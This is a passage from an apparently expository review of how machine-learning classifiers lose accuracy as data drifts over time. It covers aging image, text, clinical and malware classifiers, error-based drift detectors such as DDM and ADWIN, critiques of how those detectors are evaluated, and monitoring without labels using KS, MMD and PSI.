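|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP (frozen) | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |
| Smallest plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |

Among all 21, the most accurate networks lost about 14 points of accuracy, and the frozen encoders lost 8 to 10. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's design. A convolutional network builds its features from small regions of the image, which helps it find the details that best separate the sexes in a given period. Those details depend on hairstyles, clothing and image quality, so they stop working when fashions change. A plain network, which treats the image as one long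 list of pixels, relies on vaguer cues that stay useful for longer.

The evidence comes from maps of the pixels that most affected each network's output. Extending the training data from 1950 to 1970 concentrated the convolutional network's important pixels around the eyes. The plain network's important pixels stayed spread over the whole frame, including the background.

The explanation is plausible, but there is a simpler one for much of the pattern. More accurate networks can lose more points before they are reduced to guessing. DINOv3-S started only 16 points above guessing, so a 14-point loss would have left it 2 points above. As a share of its advantage over guessing, it lost more than the convolutional network did.

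The pattern also depends on when training ended. With a 1944 cutoff, the frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and the convolutional networks 17, the opposite of the overall result. With a cutoff of 1978 or 2012, the average network in every family did better on future years than on its last training year. This may be partly because some years are harder than others and the last cutoff leaves only one future year to test. The overall averages also include the earliest cutoffs, when the networks had seen few portraits. Every network trained only on 1905 scored close to 50% on later years, which is chance level, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

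Those early cutoffs also affect the finding that every network's accuracy falls close to chance when the gap between training and testing is long enough. A 100-year gap is possible only if training ended by 1913, so poor accuracy at that gap may reflect a shortage of training data as much as the passage of time.

Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their networks differ in size as well as design, and that the smallest convolutional and plain networks lost less accuracy than larger ones of the same kind. They also acknowledge that they ran no formal significance tests and did not isolate the cause of the pattern they describe.

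They advise developers to consider how long a classifier will run before it is retrained, because the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust. But developers usually care about future accuracy, not how far accuracy falls. The convolutional network that lost 13.7 points still had the highest future accuracy of all 21 networks, more than 8 points above the best frozen encoder. Choosing the network with the smallest loss would therefore have meant lower future accuracy in this comparison.

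### Text that ages slowly

Holzinger and Colletti also sorted research papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, using titles and abstracts. Most of the 20 models lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100), and the two worst lost 6.5 and 7.3. The loss was larger when they tested further ahead. Models trained up to 2016 typically lost a little over 2 points on average over the following nine years, and those trained up to 2024 lost a few tenths of a point in 2025.

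This looks much milder than the 8-point loss on research papers in *Wild-Time*, but the tasks are very different. Yao and colleagues classified papers into 172 subjects from their titles alone and measured accuracy, which falls when papers move between neighbouring subjects. Their example is "neural network attack", a phrase once typical of security papers that later became common in machine learning. Holzinger and Colletti's models had to tell machine learning from gravitational physics, which is easy in any year.

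The models that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves also benefited from later text, because they all used a frozen copy of RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier "trained up to 2008" could therefore draw on vocabulary that RoBERTa had picked up from text written after 2008. Nobody could have deployed that classifier in 2008, and one built with the tools of the time might have lost accuracy faster. Holzinger and Colletti say that so little was lost because RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary.

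Classifiers of product reviews seem to lose accuracy slowly too. When Koh and colleagues split reviews by year, accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. This was one of the mild shifts they left out of the main WILDS tasks.

Holzinger and Colletti found larger changes on Amazon reviews, where their models predicted the number of stars as a continuous value. The mean squared error of their best-fitting model, with the five ratings weighted equally, rose from 0.68 to 0.80. The model still had a lower error on future reviews than most of the models whose errors had grown less.

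### Severe and mild losses in hospitals

One of the steepest declines in a clinical study occurred at a Romanian hospital. Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, trained a classifier to predict whether an infection with *Acinetobacter* bacteria would resist every antibiotic. Its AUC was 0.924 in cross-validation on infections from 2020 to 2023, and 0.586 on those from 2024. The 95% confidence interval for 2024 was 0.468 to 0.695, so the classifier may have been no better than guessing. Adding the first fifth of the 2024 cases to the training data made no difference.

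The share of infections that were fully resistant fell from 76% to 38% over the same period. A change in class frequencies alone would not lower AUC, so something else must also have changed.

However, the study is weak evidence about how fast bacteria change. It covers only 270 infections, and the paper gives two sizes for the 2024 test set, 60 and 93. More seriously, the inputs include the laboratory results for 25 antibiotics, and the researchers derived the label from those same results. A classifier with that information should be accurate in any year. One drug's results were also related to the label in the wrong direction, which Luchian and colleagues flag as a possible labelling error. The collapse in 2024 could therefore come from a change in how the hospital tested or recorded infections, or from faults in the data.

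A much larger study found that models lost very little accuracy as they aged. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, used 107,653 admissions to intensive care in 15 Hong Kong hospitals. They trained ten versions of a model that predicts death, each on a different year from 2008 to 2017. They tested all ten on the same patients, admitted in 2018, so differences in how hard patients' outcomes are to predict can't affect the comparison.

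On patients from 2018, the version trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, and the one trained on 2017 data had 0.878. Using ten-year-old data instead of the previous year's lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. The best of these versions used data from 2013 and had an AUC of 0.881. A model trained on four fifths of the admissions from all years reached 0.907, but it was tested on patients from all years, not just 2018. If the test sets are comparable, more data helped at least as much as recent data.

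By contrast, AUC on the hospital deaths task in *Wild-Time* fell by 0.18 within six years. The inputs may explain much of the difference. The Hong Kong model relies mainly on measurements such as age, level of consciousness and urine output, and a patient who produced almost no urine was presumably in as much danger in 2018 as in 2008. The *Wild-Time* classifier uses only diagnosis and treatment codes. Doctors and administrators can change how they use codes even when patients stay the same, and American hospitals replaced the ICD-9 coding system with ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of the test period. Training on all years restored the AUC to 0.910, as one would expect if hospitals had changed how they used the codes but the codes still carried the same information.

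### When predicted risks drift but the ranking holds

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, studied 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, from 2010 to 2020. They divided the admissions by date into five equal groups. They fitted a model of the risk of death to the first group and tested it on the second, then refitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

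The AUC on the next group was 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and then 0.795. It was higher in the later groups because those patients were easier to rank. A model fitted to all five groups had AUCs of 0.767, 0.756, 0.787 and 0.799 on the same four groups. Each is less than 0.01 above the forward-looking result, so predicting one group ahead, typically a year or two, barely worsened the ranking.

To check calibration, Liberski and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of death in each new group to the log-odds the model had predicted. A perfectly calibrated model gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19, so the model still gave its inputs roughly the right weights. But in the last group the intercept was −0.204, which means that patients with a predicted risk of 50% really had a risk of about 45%. The average predicted risk was 44.4%, and 40.5%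 of patients died.

If health officials used the model to compare hospitals, this error would make an average unit appear to have 9% fewer deaths than expected. Its managers might credit their own care for a difference caused by the outdated model.

The weights held up even though 22 of 48 patient characteristics had a significantly different association with death in different periods. High blood pressure, for example, was associated with a lower risk of death in the first group of patients and a slightly higher risk in most later groups. Liberski and colleagues doubt that the disease changed. Doctors recorded high blood pressure in 37.5% of patients at the start and 61.1% at the end, so the diagnosis probably described a different set of people by then.

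Some of the apparent drift came from a change in which hospitals took part. The number of contributing units fell from 29 in the first group to 15 in the last. After Liberski and colleagues adjusted for the unit, only 12 of the original 22 characteristics still had a changing association with death, and only six did after they also adjusted for the other characteristics. Data pooled from several sites can therefore seem to drift when each site is stable and only the mix of sites has changed.

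Calibration can also fail within months. Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, trained a model on patients who had surgery at a Chinese hospital between January 2023 and March 2024, then tested it on 152 patients from the following five months. AUC fell only from 0.905 to 0.881, but the calibration slope was 0.58 and the intercept −1.23. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 90% had a true risk of about 51%. The estimates are imprecise with so few patients, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large error.

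The Hong Kong hospitals had a similar problem with APACHE IV, an established score they have used to monitor intensive care since 2007. Zhao and colleagues measured its AUC as 0.875, close to that of their own models trained on single years, but it overestimated deaths throughout 2008–2018. APACHE IV was developed elsewhere, so its errors may be due as much to the change of place as to its age. Zhao and colleagues report only AUC for their ten yearly versions, so it isn't known whether the 2008 version still predicted risks correctly in 2018.

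### Malware, where opponents cause the change

Unlike patients assessed by a risk model, people who write malware try to evade the classifiers that detect it. *DRMD* (2025) describes two sources of drift in Android apps. Harmless apps change as developers add features, and malicious apps change to resemble harmless ones and escape detection. *LAMDA* (2025), which presents a collection of over a million Android apps for studying drift, cites the trojan SoumniBot as an example of such evasion. SoumniBot obfuscates its manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions and from which many detectors take their inputs.

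In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained six kinds of detector on early apps and tested them on apps from the same period, the nearer later years and the most distant years. The table gives the range of average scores across the six detectors when they used features that can be read from an app without running it.

| Test apps | F1 | AUC |
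|---|---|---|
| Same period as training | 0.89–0.92 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Nearer later years | 0.39–0.44 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Most distant years | 0.28–0.36 | 0.80–0.85 |

One cause of the decline is the fixed list of features. To keep the test realistic, Kamol and colleagues had to take this list only from the 2013 training apps, so the detectors could not use any permission or system function that first appeared in later apps, however suspicious it was.

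The fall in F1 exaggerates how much the classifiers worsen, because F1 includes the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how much of the test data is malware. *Better Call Graphs* (2025), which presents another set of Android apps, suggests that changes in the mix of harmless and malicious apps may account for part of the decline over time. Its 2021 apps include 3,897 harmless ones and only 52 malicious ones. Suppose a detector always catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Its F1 is 0.86 if half of the apps are malicious, but 0.29 with the 2021 mix.

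The class mix doesn't affect AUC in this way, so the fall from about 0.98 to about 0.8 is a real loss of ability to rank malware above harmless apps. AUC fell much less than F1, and most of the detectors ranked apps from the most distant years at least as well as those from the nearer ones. F1 also varied widely in the nearer years, with standard deviations of about 0.3 for most detectors, so an average of 0.4 is a poor guide to how a detector would do in any particular test.

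Kamol and colleagues tried combining features read from each app's files with records of how the app behaves when run and a map of which functions call which. In the most distant years, the best combination raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.48 for one detector and by 0.01 to 0.15 for the other five. They picked the best combination for each detector and period after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand would probably gain less.

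Two other papers tested older detectors on apps from each year between 2017 and 2021. *Moirae* (2026) used detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, and the accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports 71.4% for the same detector in 2021. The results differ much more for DroidEvolver, whose F1 in 2021 was 0.60 in *Moirae* and 0.14 in *MARD*. In *MARD*, DroidEvolver caught 78% of malware in 2018 but only 8% in 2021. Both papers used apps from the AndroZoo archive, so the result must depend heavily on which apps the researchers sampled or how they set up the detector.

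Both papers also promote their own new detectors, which they report to be much more stable. *Moirae*'s detector stayed between about 87% and 92% accurate in all five years without training on labelled apps, although by 2021 it missed almost a quarter of the malware. These results don't show that the new detectors would resist future drift. The detectors date from 2026, and any pretrained models they use may have learned about the 2017–2021 malware after security researchers had described it. A fair test would use malware that appeared after the detectors were finished, as the tests of the older detectors did.

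## Can drift be detected from a classifier's errors?

For some classifiers, the true label arrives soon after each prediction. If a model predicts whether the price of electricity will be high or low in the next half-hour, its operators can check the answer half an hour later. They can then track the error rate and treat a rise as a sign of drift. But error rates also rise by chance, so the operators need a rule for how large a rise must be, and over how many cases, before they act.

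### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple rule, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After i cases, let p be the share of predictions so far that were wrong, and let

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

be its standard deviation, which measures how far p typically strays from the true error rate by chance. While the data is stable, p should fall or level off as the classifier learns, and s should shrink. DDM remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, here called p_min and s_min, and compares the current values with them after every case:

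- Warning: if p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min, DDM starts saving examples.
- Drift: if p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min, DDM discards the classifier and trains a new one on the examples saved since the warning.

If p + s falls back below the warning level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the classifier.

Suppose a classifier has made 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 10%, so that p_min is 0.1 and s_min is about 0.0095. The warning level is then 0.119 and the drift level 0.128. If the error rate jumps to 30% and errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 50 more cases and the alarm after about 104. The new classifier has only the 54 or so cases in between to learn from.

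After 10,000 stable cases, the same jump takes about 308 cases to trigger the alarm. The drift level is closer to 10% than before, but p averages each new error with ten times as many old results. The delay grows roughly with the square root of the stable period. Small changes take much longer to detect; a rise from 10% to 12% after 10,000 stable cases would take about 4,800 cases to trigger the alarm.

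Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial streams in which the correct rule changed after every 1,000 examples. On one of them, DDM reduced a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. A perceptron, which can learn only simple linear rules, gained little or nothing on most of the streams. The researchers also trained a decision tree on two years of electricity prices from New South Wales and tested it on the final day. Its error was 10.4% with DDM and 18.7% when it trained on all the earlier data. That day had only 48 half-hourly predictions, so the tree made 5 mistakes with DDM and 9 without. On the final week, it made about 67 mistakes in 336 predictions with DDM and 79 without.

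DDM raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time, and Gama and colleagues took this as evidence that it resists false alarms. But *What Changed?* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.65 and a miss rate of 0.05 for DDM on simulated streams of 20,000 examples, with detection delays of 21 to 660 examples. Gama and colleagues describe the drift level as 99% confidence, but that would apply only to a single test. DDM repeats its test after every example, and it compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, which was probably low partly by luck.

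Many later detectors adjust the same idea. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes one called EDDM, which tracks the number of cases between consecutive errors. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap, warns when this sum falls below 95% of its highest value, and signals drift at 90%. Khan and Sadaoui write that EDDM detects gradual changes better than DDM, but noise makes it more prone to false alarms.

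### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which does not average new errors with old ones. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. After each new result, it tries every possible cut of the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It signals a change if, at any cut, the error rates of the two parts differ by at least

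ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁

The operator chooses δ, the upper limit on the chance of an alarm at any one step when the true error rate has not changed within the window. The threshold ε is large when either part of the window is small, because an error rate estimated from few results is imprecise. The n inside the logarithm raises the threshold slightly to allow for the number of cuts. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the oldest results, and the window then grows again while the error rate is stable.

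With δ = 0.002, ADWIN takes about 225 cases to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30% after 1,000 stable cases, and about 215 after 10,000. It is therefore slower than DDM after a short stable period and faster after a long one. Practical versions use a variant of the formula that accounts for the variance of the results, which shortens the delay somewhat. Trying every cut is slow when the window is long, so Bifet and Gavaldà also give a faster version that needs less memory.

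### What the error rate leaves out

DDM and ADWIN cannot distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In the earlier example with inputs of kinds A and B, the covariate shift raises the error rate from 6% to 9%, and the concept shift raises it to 16%. Given enough cases, both shifts would trigger the same alarm, although only the concept shift changes the correct labels.

The error rate can also fall during drift. If the covariate shift ran in the opposite direction, from mostly A to mostly B, errors would become rarer. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) gives another example, a simulated stream in which the true boundary between two classes rotates steadily while a model learns from each new example. The error rate falls throughout the drift because the model is catching up with the boundary.

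### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is ill-posed, whether a detector uses errors or inputs. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A detector never has access to the distribution at a single moment. It has only examples collected over a stretch of time, so it has to choose a window of them and divide it.
2. What the detector finds depends on the cut. In their example, the mean of a variable rises steadily from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector cuts the window in the middle, the means of the two halves are only about 5 apart. A later cut would describe the present better and the past worse.
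3. To choose the right cut, one would have to know when and how the data changed, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.
4. Real streams have no record of when drift occurred, so nobody can check whether an alarm was correct.

They conclude that an alarm shows, at best, that the chosen samples look different, and not that the process behind them has changed.

The second premise supports a weaker conclusion. In the example, the halves differ by several standard deviations, so almost any detector would signal drift, and Gower-Winter and colleagues say they are not commenting on whether one would. The choice of cut affects how large the drift appears more than whether any appears. ADWIN also tries many cuts. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) describes a method that needs no cut. It labels each example with its arrival time and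 tests whether the data and the time are statistically independent, although someone still has to decide how far back the window goes.

If the examples were independent draws, a test with a controlled false-alarm rate would seldom signal drift unless something had changed. But neighbouring examples in real streams are often related. A few days of unusual weather can make the two parts of a window look different, even if weather still affects prices as it always has. This dependence between examples seems a better reason to distrust alarms than the choice of where to split the window.

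Some data streams contain changes whose dates are known. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) describes one in the electricity data. On 2 May, wholesale trading began between New South Wales and neighbouring markets, and three inputs that had been constant started to vary. The dates of changes in the INSECTS stream are also known, because it contains recordings of insects at temperatures that researchers controlled. Researchers can use these dates to count the changes that a detector misses. False alarms are still hard to count, because other changes may have occurred between the known dates.

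### Detectors against fixed schedules

Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested whether detectors improve accuracy. They used 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples, and had each model predict an example's label before learning from it. They paired two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive), with DDM, ADWIN and two detectors that need no labels. After each alarm, the classifier started learning from scratch.

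For comparison, they reset the same classifiers on a schedule, after every 60 examples on most streams. They also retrained two random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, after every batch, one on only the latest batch and the other on all past data. Batches had 50 examples on most streams and up to 5,000 on the largest. The table gives accuracy on five of the streams.

| Stream | Hoeffding tree, never reset | Tree reset by DDM | Tree reset on a schedule | Forest, latest batch | Forest, all past data |
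|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 80.2% | 86.1% | 86.0% | 81.9% | 78.2% |
| Forest cover | 79.7% | 85.3% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 54.9% | 60.5% | 40.0% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| Weather | 72.6% | 71.4% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 79.1% |
| Buildings in Venice | 27.3% | 41.5% | 53.9% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

The forest trained on all past data beat the tree with DDM on 9 of the 11 streams. However, forests are usually more accurate than single trees, with or without drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it has a detector. Comparisons within one type of classifier gave mixed results. The Hoeffding tree did better with DDM than with scheduled resets on 7 of the 11 streams, but naive Bayes did better with scheduled resets on 9.

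The Adaptive Random Forest, in which each tree has its own ADWIN detector, is a fairer comparison for the scheduled forests. It had the best median rank of all the methods and beat the forest trained on all past data on 6 streams. But it learned from each example immediately, while the scheduled forests had to wait for the end of each batch. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made it wait too, the forest trained on all past data beat it on 8 of the 11 streams, and the forest trained on the latest batch beat it on 7. At least one of the two beat it on every stream, though a developer would not know in advance which one to use.

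A follow-up on 24 streams, *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026), compared only single trees, which removes the advantage of forests. Ordinary decision trees, retrained every 50 examples on the latest 500, ranked well above Hoeffding trees with detectors. Both studies assume that the operator can store labelled examples, so their results do not apply where each example can be used only once, the setting many stream methods were designed for.

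### The illusion of progress

In the follow-up, the Hoeffding trees did noticeably better than the retrained trees on a few streams, including electricity prices and forest cover. Labels in both streams tend to repeat, and researchers have known for over a decade that this can make a detector look better than it is.

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, examined the electricity data, which more than 40 drift experiments had used. The task is to predict whether the price will be up or down relative to its average over the previous day, and 58% of the labels are "down". Predicting that each label will repeat the last one is right 85.3% of the time, because the price stays up or down for long periods. If the labels were independent, the same method would be right 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time.

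Žliobaitė then considered a detector that raises alarms at random, paired with a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts from the labels it has seen since the last alarm. With no alarms, the classifier always predicts "down" and scores 58%. With an alarm after every example, it always repeats the last label and scores 85%. In between, accuracy rises with the number of alarms, even though the alarms are unrelated to drift. Of 12 classifiers that Žliobaitė ran on the data, only two beat 85.3%, and a version with DDM scored 82.7%. Eleven of 17 published results were also below 85.3%.

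In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, extended the criticism to the usual test of new detectors, in which researchers replaced the classifier at each alarm and took higher accuracy as evidence of better detection. Bifet showed that a procedure that detects no change at all can also raise accuracy in this test. He attributed this to the dependence between neighbouring examples and proposed that researchers stop evaluating detectors only through classifiers. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* found the same pattern with its own detectors on real streams. Making them less cautious produced more alarms and higher accuracy, so the paper drew no strong conclusions from accuracy alone.

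The illusion can't explain every gain from a detector. On the insect stream with abrupt changes, predicting the previous label is right only 25% of the time. DDM still raised the Hoeffding tree's accuracy from 54.9% to 60.5%, while resetting the tree every 60 examples lowered it to 40.0%. This suggests that DDM's resets were well timed, but resetting every 60 examples also leaves the tree with very little data. A better control would reset the tree as often as DDM did, but at random times.

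### Scoring alarms directly

If researchers know when the drifts occurred, they can score the alarms themselves. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, reviews eight measures, including the share of drifts that a detector misses, the average delay before it detects a drift, and the average time between false alarms. A fourth measure, the mean time ratio, combines these three:

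mean time ratio = (time between false alarms / detection delay) × (1 − share missed)

A detector with false alarms 2,000 examples apart, an average delay of 100 and a 20% miss rate would score 16.

Komorniczak tested how well accuracy reflects these measures, using simulated streams and alarms raised at random. Each alarm replaced the classifier with one trained on new data. Higher accuracy was most strongly associated with fewer missed drifts, but it was also associated with more false alarms and with alarms further from any real drift. On two of the seven kinds of simulated stream, accuracy was almost unrelated to any of the measures because the drifts barely affected the classifier. Random alarms allow a wide range of detection quality, but real detectors make more systematic mistakes, so the relationships might differ for them.

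Direct scores have problems too. The mean time ratio is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector gets no score. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) notes that scores also depend on which classifier produces the errors and on how soon after a drift an alarm must come to count as a detection. In the DDM example with 10,000 stable cases, the alarm came 308 cases after the drift. It would count as a detection if the limit were 500 cases, but as both a missed drift and a false alarm if the limit were 250.

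### Classifiers that adapt before the alarm

A detector that uses errors may miss drift if the classifier adapts quickly. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) tracked an adaptive model's error rate on the electricity data. The rate settled at about 14.6%, without the abrupt jumps that Gama and colleagues found with a decision tree in 2004. The paper suggests that the model's ability to adapt explains the difference.

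Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, using an Adaptive Random Forest of ten trees and a separate monitor of its errors. The monitor keeps a running total that never goes below zero. For each case, it adds 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, then subtracts an allowance slightly above the normal error rate. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. If the error rate jumps by 33 percentage points and the allowance is 1 point above normal, the total grows by 0.32 per case on average, so it needs about 156 cases to reach a threshold of 50. If the forest recovers after 100 cases, the total peaks at around 32 and then falls, and no alarm sounds.

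With a threshold of 50, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the simulated drifts, whatever their size. With a threshold of 25, it missed every drift that raised the error rate by less than 11 points, 8% of those that raised it by about 33 points, and 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. The largest drifts were harder to detect than medium ones because the forest adapted to them faster. A threshold of 8 caught most drifts of over 15 points, but it would cause too many false alarms on noisy data. Minato and colleagues point out that drifts in SEA, a popular simulated benchmark, raise the error rate by at most 21 points, which may be why earlier researchers had not noticed the problem.

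The forest replaces a tree when that tree's own detector signals drift, but these replacements only partly explained why the monitor missed drifts. When Minato and colleagues blocked the replacements, the monitor with a threshold of 50 caught 49 of 100 drifts of 33 points, up from none. The remaining trees kept learning from new examples, and this learning accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors.

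ADWIN mostly avoids the problem because it compares parts of a window rather than accumulating a total. On simulated financial data, it detected 1,063 of 1,080 drifts in the adaptive forest's errors, while a running-total monitor detected none. That monitor detected 932 when applied to a plain Hoeffding tree. But ADWIN has to run its test often enough. River, a Python library for data streams, runs it only once every 32 cases by default. In a separate experiment with that setting, ADWIN missed more than half of the drifts above 35 points.

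On noisy data, the adaptive forest caused the opposite problem, too many alarms. One of the insect streams contains a single gradual change, but the running-total monitor raised 7 alarms with a Hoeffding tree and 86 with the adaptive forest. The forest sometimes replaces a good tree by mistake, and the new tree's early errors look like drift.

Minato and colleagues' main remedy is to monitor a forest that does not adapt, which made every large simulated drift detectable. But after the largest drift, this forest's accuracy was about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. An operator could avoid this loss of accuracy by using the adaptive forest for predictions and the other only to detect drift. If only accurate predictions matter, a missed alarm does little harm, because the adaptive forest has already recovered.

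### Other uses for an alarm

The case for detectors is stronger when the aim is to understand a change, not just to trigger a reset. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept this. They say detection currently has the wrong purpose, and they want detectors to report where and how the data changed.

Gower-Winter and Krempl explain that where drift occurs affects how a classifier should adapt. After a drift, some regions of the input space may be new, some may be unchanged, and in others the old labels may now be wrong. The classifier needs new examples in the new regions and can stay as it is in the unchanged ones. It needs to forget old examples only where the old and new labels conflict. Resetting the whole classifier after an alarm discards useful knowledge about the unchanged regions.

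The detector in *What Changed?* identifies the kind of drift by measuring shifts in the inputs separately from shifts in the relationship between inputs and labels. On the insect stream with five known changes, it detected all five and classed each as a mixture of the two. It also found that three of the six periods separated by these changes were nearly identical, which matches how the researchers had varied the temperature. An operator who knew this could reuse an old classifier instead of training a new one. On simulated streams, the detector had no false alarms or misses and always identified the kind of drift, but each stream contained either one clear type of change or none.

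An alarm can also prompt people to look for a cause that retraining would hide. Suppose a laboratory starts recording some results incorrectly. The classifier's measured error rate rises because its predictions no longer match the recorded labels. If the hospital retrains on a schedule, the new classifier will learn the incorrect labels and the measured error rate will fall again. Someone who investigated an alarm could find the mistake and correct the records. Similarly, the mammography classifier that flagged too many women after a software upgrade needed a new threshold. Staff could set it properly only once they knew about the upgrade.

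False alarms take up staff time, and the acceptable delay depends on how quickly cases arrive. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day would reach the 308 cases in the DDM example in about three days, but one that sees ten a week would need seven months.

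## What can be monitored when the true labels are missing or late?

DDM and ADWIN require a record of which predictions were wrong, and many operators don't find out for months. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), fraud labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive, and consumer loans take 12 to 36 months to mature. Until the labels arrive, operators can monitor only the inputs and the classifier's outputs.

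### Identical inputs, opposite labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled target data without assumptions about the shift, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and unlimited target inputs. The assumptions must be strong enough to determine P(y|x) in the target.

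A classifier's accuracy cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. Suppose two hospitals have the same scans, but every scan labelled "ill" at one is labelled "healthy" at the other, and vice versa. A classifier that classifies 90% of the scans correctly at one hospital classifies only 10% correctly at the other. Any method that uses only scans and outputs gets the same data from both hospitals, so it gives the same accuracy estimate for both. An estimate of 90% would be 80 points too high at one of them. An estimate of 50%, which minimizes the larger of the two errors, would still be wrong by 40 points at both.

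Milder shifts cause the same problem. In the earlier medical test example, either label shift or covariate shift could explain the fall in positive results. The test's accuracy is 90% if the cause was label shift and about 93.5% if it was covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that no single method can be right in both cases.

An operator who knows whether covariate shift or label shift occurred can estimate accuracy by reweighting the classifier's errors on the source data, using the same weights that would adapt the classifier to that shift. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels depends on some assumption about the kind of shift, whether or not it is stated.

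### Tests on the inputs

The simplest monitors compare recent inputs with a reference set, usually from the training period. Three measures are common:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes one numerical feature at a time. For every possible value, it compares the share of reference cases at or below that value with the share of new cases. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.
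- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes all the features together, using a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Its square is the average similarity between two reference inputs, plus the average between two new inputs, minus twice the average between a reference input and a new one.
- The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into bins. If p is a bin's share of the reference cases and q its share of the new cases, the index is the sum of (q − p) × ln(q/p) over all bins. A common rule in industry treats anything above 0.2 as drift.

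None of these measures uses the classifier's errors. In the worked example with inputs of kinds A and B, the covariate shift lowers accuracy by three points and has a PSI of 1.66, eight times the usual alarm level of 0.2, whereas the concept shift lowers accuracy by ten points and has a PSI of zero. If the share of A rose only from 20% to 41%, the PSI would exceed the alarm level, although accuracy would fall by just one point.

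In Solozobov's study of 1.37 million consumer loans made over 11 years, changing the labels but not the inputs had no effect on any of four monitors in any period, because the monitors never use the labels. Solozobov also found that, with a fixed reference set, ordinary changes in the loans over the years pushed the combined alert score to its maximum in later periods. Further damage could not raise the score, although the underlying PSI values still responded.

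Input features can shift without consistently harming a classifier's performance. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) used KS tests to compare the earlier and later halves of IEEE-CIS, a well-known fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions. At a significance level of 0.001, 190 of the 428 features had shifted, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Yet a classifier's performance fell over time for some choices of dates and not for others.

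Sample size probably explains part of this. With 295,000 transactions in each half, a KS test at that level flags a gap of only about half a percentage point. A gap that small can be real without affecting the predictions. But the classifier may also have been less stable than the result suggests. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, so if Dasari measured accuracy here, as in the rest of the study, a decline in fraud detection could have gone unnoticed.

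Testing the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs can avoid some irrelevant alarms, because a change in the feature distribution that doesn't alter the outputs no longer causes one. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a method that runs KS tests on the predicted class probabilities. It can detect artificial changes to images, such as crops and rotations, from about 200 examples. However, the outputs also change when nothing is wrong, for instance when more of a clinic's patients really are ill.

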